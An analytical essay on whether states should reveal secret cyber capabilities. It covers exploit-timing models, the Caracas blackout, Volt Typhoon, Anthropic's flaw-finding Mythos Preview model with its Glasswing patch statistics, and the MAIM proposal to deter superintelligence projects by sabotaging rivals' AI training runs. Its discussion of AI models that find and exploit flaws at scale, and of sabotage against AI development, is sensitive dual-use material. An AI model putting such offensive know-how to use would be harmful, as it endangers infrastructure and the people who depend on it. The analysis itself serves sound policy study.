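Suppose a state holds an exploit that it can benefit from only once, either by using it or by revealing it. Doing so gains the state 10 in an ordinary year and 100 in a major crisis, which happens one year in ten. If an unused, unrevealed exploit has an 80 percent chance of surviving to the next year, waiting for a crisis has an expected value of about 29, so the state should wait. If the chance is only 30 percent, waiting for a crisis is worth about 4, and the state should take the 10 now. Waiting is the better choice only when the chance of survival is above about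 53 percent.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, accept that states should sometimes spend a secret in a crisis, but by showing it rather than fighting with it. Their formal model gives three situations in which this is rational:

- **To substitute for force.** A much stronger state faces a rival that underestimates it. Revealing a new weapon corrects the mistake more cheaply than a military confrontation.
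- **To reduce risk.** The two sides are about equal, but one is gambling, perhaps because its leaders feel they are already losing. The other reveals a capability to make them reconsider.
- **To compensate for setbacks.** A state has performed badly in another war and wants to stop its rivals from marking it down. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons for this reason after its losses in Ukraine.

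The model has two states, an aggressor and a defender, that see their competition as zero-sum and are unsure of each other's strength. It also requires the rival to notice the disclosure, understand it and revise its estimate. Jensen and colleagues chose a model because states hide and exaggerate their power, which makes the historical record unreliable. That is a fair reason, but it means their scenarios about Taiwan and the South China Sea illustrate the model rather than test it.

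The conditions themselves also have problems. None of the three takes into account how quickly the rival could counter the revealed capability, although the report warns elsewhere that a disclosure may give the rival time to do so. The second relies on leaders who are gambling recklessly to respond sensibly to new information about their odds. A state that wants to compensate for setbacks also has an obvious motive to bluff, and its rivals will know this.

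Lewis had studied the same question for the Air Force and concluded that a major disclosure in a crisis would seldom, if ever, be worthwhile. It might impress technical experts, but the message could be distorted before it reaches the leaders who make the decision. Those leaders usually enter a crisis for political reasons, which a change in the military balance may not remove. If they do back down, the rivalry continues and they can work on a countermeasure. Long likewise notes that an adversary that drops a territorial claim can repair its vulnerabilities and return in two years, unless the other side has secured its gain. Lewis and Long seem to me to have the stronger argument about cyber capabilities, because the advantage they give may disappear before any settlement is firmly established.

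### The Caracas blackout

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro while parts of the city were without power. President Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had been "layering different effects" to open a path for the raid. Cyber Command told reporters that it was "proud to support" the operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*.

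None of these officials said that hackers had turned off the lights, and the evidence that they did is circumstantial. The experts Axios interviewed noted that the blackout hit only areas where the raid took place, that the lights went off at once without flickering, and that power returned at several substations within two hours, which would be surprising if bombs had destroyed them. Venezuela's state power company said that someone had knocked out substations as part of the operation, which they could have done in several ways. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defence institute, points to graphite bombs, which disable electrical grids, and to jamming of radars and air defences. A former White House cyber official also told Axios that spies or Venezuelan accomplices might have flipped switches by hand.

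This protected the method about as well as any disclosure could. The effect was public, but Venezuelan engineers still had to work out whether malware, an insider or a bomb had caused it. They could inspect their control systems and change access to them, but the underlying weakness would take much longer to fix, because Venezuela gets roughly 70 to 80 percent of its electricity from one dam and its grid has been poorly maintained for years. That makes disclosure fairly safe by Green and Long's second test. However, RUSI adds that large cyber effects could have exposed access that the United States would later want for spying on the post-Maduro government.

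A deterrent effect is much harder to find. The officials spoke after the raid had succeeded, so the hint did nothing to make Maduro back down beforehand. It may have impressed other governments, but they had also just watched the United States fly about 150 aircraft into a foreign country and remove its president, and there is no obvious way to separate the two effects. The hint is also poor evidence of what American hackers could do to a well-maintained grid, since most experts attributed Venezuela's huge blackout in 2019 to decaying infrastructure. Maduro had blamed that blackout on an American cyberattack, so his government was ready to believe in the capability long before anyone in Washington hinted at it.

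### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

Security researchers use the name Volt Typhoon for years of intrusions into computer networks at American ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged Beijing's role at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024 and linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", though most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* reports that the Americans were startled because Chinese officials had usually blamed a criminal group.

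So the public record contains anonymous accounts of a hint. The Americans interpreted it as a threat that their water supply may suffer if they support Taiwan, which is plausible. American officials had already said publicly in 2024 that Beijing wanted a foothold from which its army could quickly launch damaging attacks, as Slashdot's *WSJ Says China 'Acknowledged Its Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks'* recounts.

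Because of that earlier exposure, the United States knew about the campaign and was already looking for the intruders, so the Chinese officials' hint gave away little that would help it patch. The hint added a motive. In Gartzke and Lindsay's table, this would be an attempt at coercion if the Americans had found the intrusions but could not remove them all, and closer to a bluff if they had removed them all. Probably neither government knows exactly which case applies. American operators could still hunt for hidden access and replace old equipment, and the hint gave them another reason to do it.

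No deterrent effect is visible here either, but one would be hard to see. American policy on Taiwan has many causes, and the only effect of a successful threat might be that Washington quietly declined to take a risk. Neuman and Poznansky argued for private threats on the grounds that the target can concede without losing face. But once the Journal reported the Geneva remarks, any American concession on Taiwan risked looking like a response to them.

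## What changes when the secret is an AI capability

In most cases so far, the secret was a way into a particular network. An AI developer may have three things to hide: a software flaw its model has found, the model itself, and its progress toward a stronger model. A rival that learns about the flaw can patch it. If it learns about the model, it has nothing specific to patch, but it can search its own systems harder for flaws and try to build or steal a similar one. If it learns about the progress, it may try to sabotage the project before it finishes.

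### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

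Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders a head start, because it expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them. It also said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with American officials, but it did not present the model as a deterrent. Glasswing is therefore an example of what happens when an owner publicly discloses a capability that states would normally hide, but it isn't evidence of whether such a deterrent works.

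Anthropic was more careful with the flaws than with the model. It described a few that developers had already patched, such as a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could use the bug to crash it. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the flaw's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match.

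This form of selective disclosure reveals nothing the target could patch, but it would make a poor threat. The target can't tell a hash of a real exploit from a hash of gibberish until the owner reveals the original, and then the target can patch the flaw. At best, a long record of hashes that turned out to match real exploits would make the next one easier to believe.

Patching the OpenBSD bug did not stop Mythos Preview from finding others. It had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. Gartzke's objection to cyber reputations was that success against last year's software is little evidence of success against this year's, but a model can search this year's software too. Such a model would also help with Neuman and Poznansky's plan to reveal one exploit as evidence of a larger arsenal, because a target that knows its opponent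 has the model has good reason to expect more exploits.

An attacker whose AI model is good at finding flaws may therefore be able to reveal that general skill without losing it, even though it would lose the use of any single flaw it revealed. But the attacker still has to get into a particular network and stay hidden there. It might convince a rival that it is dangerous in general without convincing the rival that its own missiles won't launch.

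Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, doubts that the model changes much about deterrence. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, he said it might have "some brandishing value" for a country, but he thought a government that wanted to use it for offence would keep it secret so that nobody went looking for the software flaws. He has long argued that cyber operations are better for stealing information and quietly improving a country's position than for sending signals.

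People did search for flaws after Anthropic announced its model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. Anthropic also reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 600 flaws in July, a record at the time. However, Anthropic had also given its partners the model. A state that announced such a model but kept it to itself would alarm its rivals without giving them the means to search, so they would probably patch more slowly until they had a similar model of their own.

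Adversaries may not take long to get the same capability. Joyce (2026), who once ran the NSA's hacking unit, predicted in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* that they would have it within eighteen months, and perhaps within six. Aspen Digital reports that British and American government evaluators found Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, well below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. Even so, a researcher had already used it to find new vulnerabilities.

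It is hard to tell how much the announcement helped rivals catch up. They learned that the goal was achievable, but models were improving quickly anyway. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Allison and Herzog's warning about copying seems more serious here than for submarine tracking, although Buchanan expects the computing power required, and export controls on chips, to slow some countries down.

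### Thousands of reports, hundreds of fixes

The cyber commitment problem assumes that a target will fix the flaws it learns about. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software gives a rough idea of how long this takes. In early November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to a count by the security firm VulnCheck cited in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since early September.

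The true picture is somewhat better. For the same date, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the higher figure includes every flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Some reports also didn't need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, reviewed 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity.

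Even by the more favourable count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, about one in sixteen, according to figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* quoted by Coopersmith (2026). Users then have to install the patches. Flaws also wait for review before they are reported. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws, and Anthropic calls human review the slowest step.

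A target can concentrate on fixing one serious flaw, but if it learns about thousands at once, many will stay open for months. A state with a flaw-finding model might therefore reveal many exploits and still have enough left to be dangerous, especially against the old industrial equipment that Joyce expects to remain unpatched. A military command would presumably fix flaws faster than volunteers with a backlog, so the ledger is weaker evidence about the nuclear systems that worry Gartzke and Lindsay.

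Those counts involve flaws that someone had described in full, but defenders may need much less information to find a flaw. In October 2026, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose team heard from one of the researchers that something was coming in PHP and found the flaw independently that same night.

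If the name of the affected software is now enough to find the flaw, a state that keeps its threat vague to protect an exploit would have to make it even vaguer, and so even less convincing. One episode can't establish how often the name would be enough, but a threatened government would have good reason to search its own code.

### Using a zero-day before it expires

If AI is about to find and help patch the flaws that intelligence agencies have been saving, the agencies may have a reason to use them now. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, an online essay written shortly after the Mythos announcement, raises this possibility and several objections to it. (Its author admits to having no substantial background in cybersecurity.)

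In the previous section's example, where an exploit was worth 10 in an ordinary year and 100 in a rare crisis, the owner should save it only if its chance of surviving each year is above about 53 percent. If AI halves that chance from 80 percent to 40, the value of waiting falls from about 29 to about 6, and the owner should use the exploit now for 10.

The essay's first objection is that AI may not find the same flaws as the best human hackers. Another is that using an exploit in a crisis may be worth far more than ordinary use. If crisis use is worth 500 in the example, waiting is worth about 31 even with a 40 percent chance that the exploit survives, so the owner should still wait. The essay also suggests that agencies expecting to get good AI tools will feel less urgency because they will value their current stockpile less. That is true, but they might also use their exploits more freely,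 since an exploit that is easy to replace is not worth saving.

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Anthropic Mythos* predicts that companies will patch exploits states have held for years and that intelligence services will scramble for new access. It asserts that states already had exploits for some of the flaws Mythos found, but offers no evidence. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Skilled spies may have used others unnoticed, but the count doesn't support the idea that Glasswing is depleting states' stockpiles of exploits.

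A little more evidence suggests that secret flaws now stay secret for less time. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, and VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first. But Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so part of the rise may be older duplicates that were recorded late.

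Agencies can also report a flaw to the software's maker while the report is still useful. The US government has a formal process for deciding which zero-days to keep for offensive operations, and *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that this process must change because AI is discovering so many flaws. A shorter expected life weakens the case for keeping a flaw in reserve, but it does not by itself determine whether a government should use the flaw or report it.

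### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The secret in this case is a state's progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They argue that a state with sole control of such a system could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals would start with covert interference and move up to open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres if necessary. Expecting this, each state would hold back from a bid for dominance.

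The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM deters mostly by denial rather than punishment. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that it does not depend on retaliation, because the threat is that the project will fail. Their clearest example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors.

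MAIM requires rivals to know how far along each other's projects are. The owner of the Doomsday Machine should have announced it, because he would have been safer if others had known about it. But a state close to superintelligence may be attacked if its rivals find out, so it has good reason to hide its progress, or even to spread false information that makes it look further behind.

Jason Ross Arnold sets out four obstacles to watching a rival in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

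- **Poor indicators.** Chips, computing power and data centres are visible, but new algorithms and designs matter too. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that it had developed for much less than its American competitors spent.
- **Speed.** A breakthrough might come and go before foreign intelligence can recognise it.
- **Dispersed work.** At least a dozen American laboratories build frontier models, some of them across several sites, and Chinese ones are probably harder to infiltrate.
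- **Escalation through spying.** The access needed to monitor a project can also be used to steal from it, so the watched state may treat monitoring as an attempt to win the race.

A state that misses a rival's AI breakthrough may be dominated. Fear of this makes states more likely to mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence and attack a harmless cloud-computing project.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They think that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, and that states can agree on inspections and other forms of verification. They also point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, out of reach of physical attack.

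They are right that poor visibility would make any such race dangerous. But MAIM needs good visibility to deter, so pointing out that the alternatives have the same problem isn't enough. The point about data centres also answers only part of Arnold's objection, because a satellite can find the building but can't show whether the chips inside are running a customer-service chatbot or designing the next model.

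Inspections could reveal more about a rival's AI work. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes demanding them under threat of sabotage, but *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure them. MIRI thinks the state could avoid this problem only by threatening something else, such as assets unrelated to dangerous AI work, which would look like blackmail.

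Even a well-informed threat may not be strong enough. Suppose a state is deciding whether to pursue superintelligence. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage stops it, *G* its gain if it succeeds, and *L* whatever it loses from being sabotaged beyond what it would lose by stopping voluntarily. Pursuing the project then pays if

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*.

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 25, sabotage must have at least an 80 percent chance of working to deter the state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue, as Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, that stopping leaves the state essentially as badly off as being sabotaged, since it loses its program either way. That would put *L* close to zero, so only near-certain sabotage would deter the state.

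MIRI doubts that sabotage can be nearly certain to succeed. Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and developers can go back to a saved copy if a training run is corrupted. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. Threatening wider attacks would raise *L*, but MIRI thinks that kind of punishment is much more likely to escalate out of control.

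Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Protecting a project against sabotage takes resources away from research, and a threat aimed at intelligence recursion could push the state toward safer methods. This is a reasonable defence, but it supports a more modest claim than that nobody will bid for dominance.

### Malware, missiles and the promise not to patch

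The cyber commitment problem seems to apply to MAIM's threats of cyber sabotage, though this is an inference from Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, which predates MAIM. To convince a rival that it can corrupt a training run, a state might have to reveal how it would get in, and the rival could then shut it out. A missile threat avoids this problem because the rival already knows that missiles exist and can't move or bury a huge data centre after learning that a missile is aimed at it.

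Missiles have a different weakness. A state can easily display them, but a rival may doubt that anyone would bomb a nuclear power's territory to stop a computing project. The state would be more willing to use malware, which is harder to display. MAIM's escalation ladder is meant to connect the two, with the state starting with limited sabotage and threatening more severe attacks later. But every intrusion the rival discovers helps it improve its defences, so the early steps may use up the covert options and leave only the dangerous ones.

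A state may be able to make a general threat of sabotage believable without revealing any particular intrusion, but only while security at AI laboratories is widely known to be lax. Hendrycks and Khoja describe it as remarkably lax at most of them. MAIM accordingly calls for states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This amounts to a promise not to patch, which Gartzke and Lindsay say a target cannot credibly make. The promise would be especially hard to keep here, because a laboratory needs much the same security to keep out thieves and criminals.

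### Showing restraint

A state could also try to avoid sabotage by convincing its rivals that it isn't seeking dominance. Saying so isn't enough, for the reason Fearon gave: a state that was seeking dominance would say the same thing. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines which signals about AI are costly enough to be believed. A government or company can make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. It can also pay for safety testing upfront, accept continuing costs such as monitoring the chips in its data centres, or invest in more interpretable models, which may repay the expense later.

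One example from Imbrie and colleagues is Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of its chatbot Claude until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. They treat the delay as a costly signal of restraint because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first to market.

Withholding Mythos Preview was a similar sacrifice, but a rival government might not have found it reassuring. Anthropic and many of its partners had already been using the model for weeks when the public learned of it. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer is withholding a model out of caution or to keep the benefits for itself. AI research by AI systems, which is MAIM's main concern, needs no public release.

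Monitoring chips would reveal more than watching for new products, because it would also cover models that companies use only internally. Hendrycks and Khoja favour checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and describe early work on them as promising. But if inspectors learn enough to recognise an intelligence recursion, they may also learn how to copy it or where to strike.
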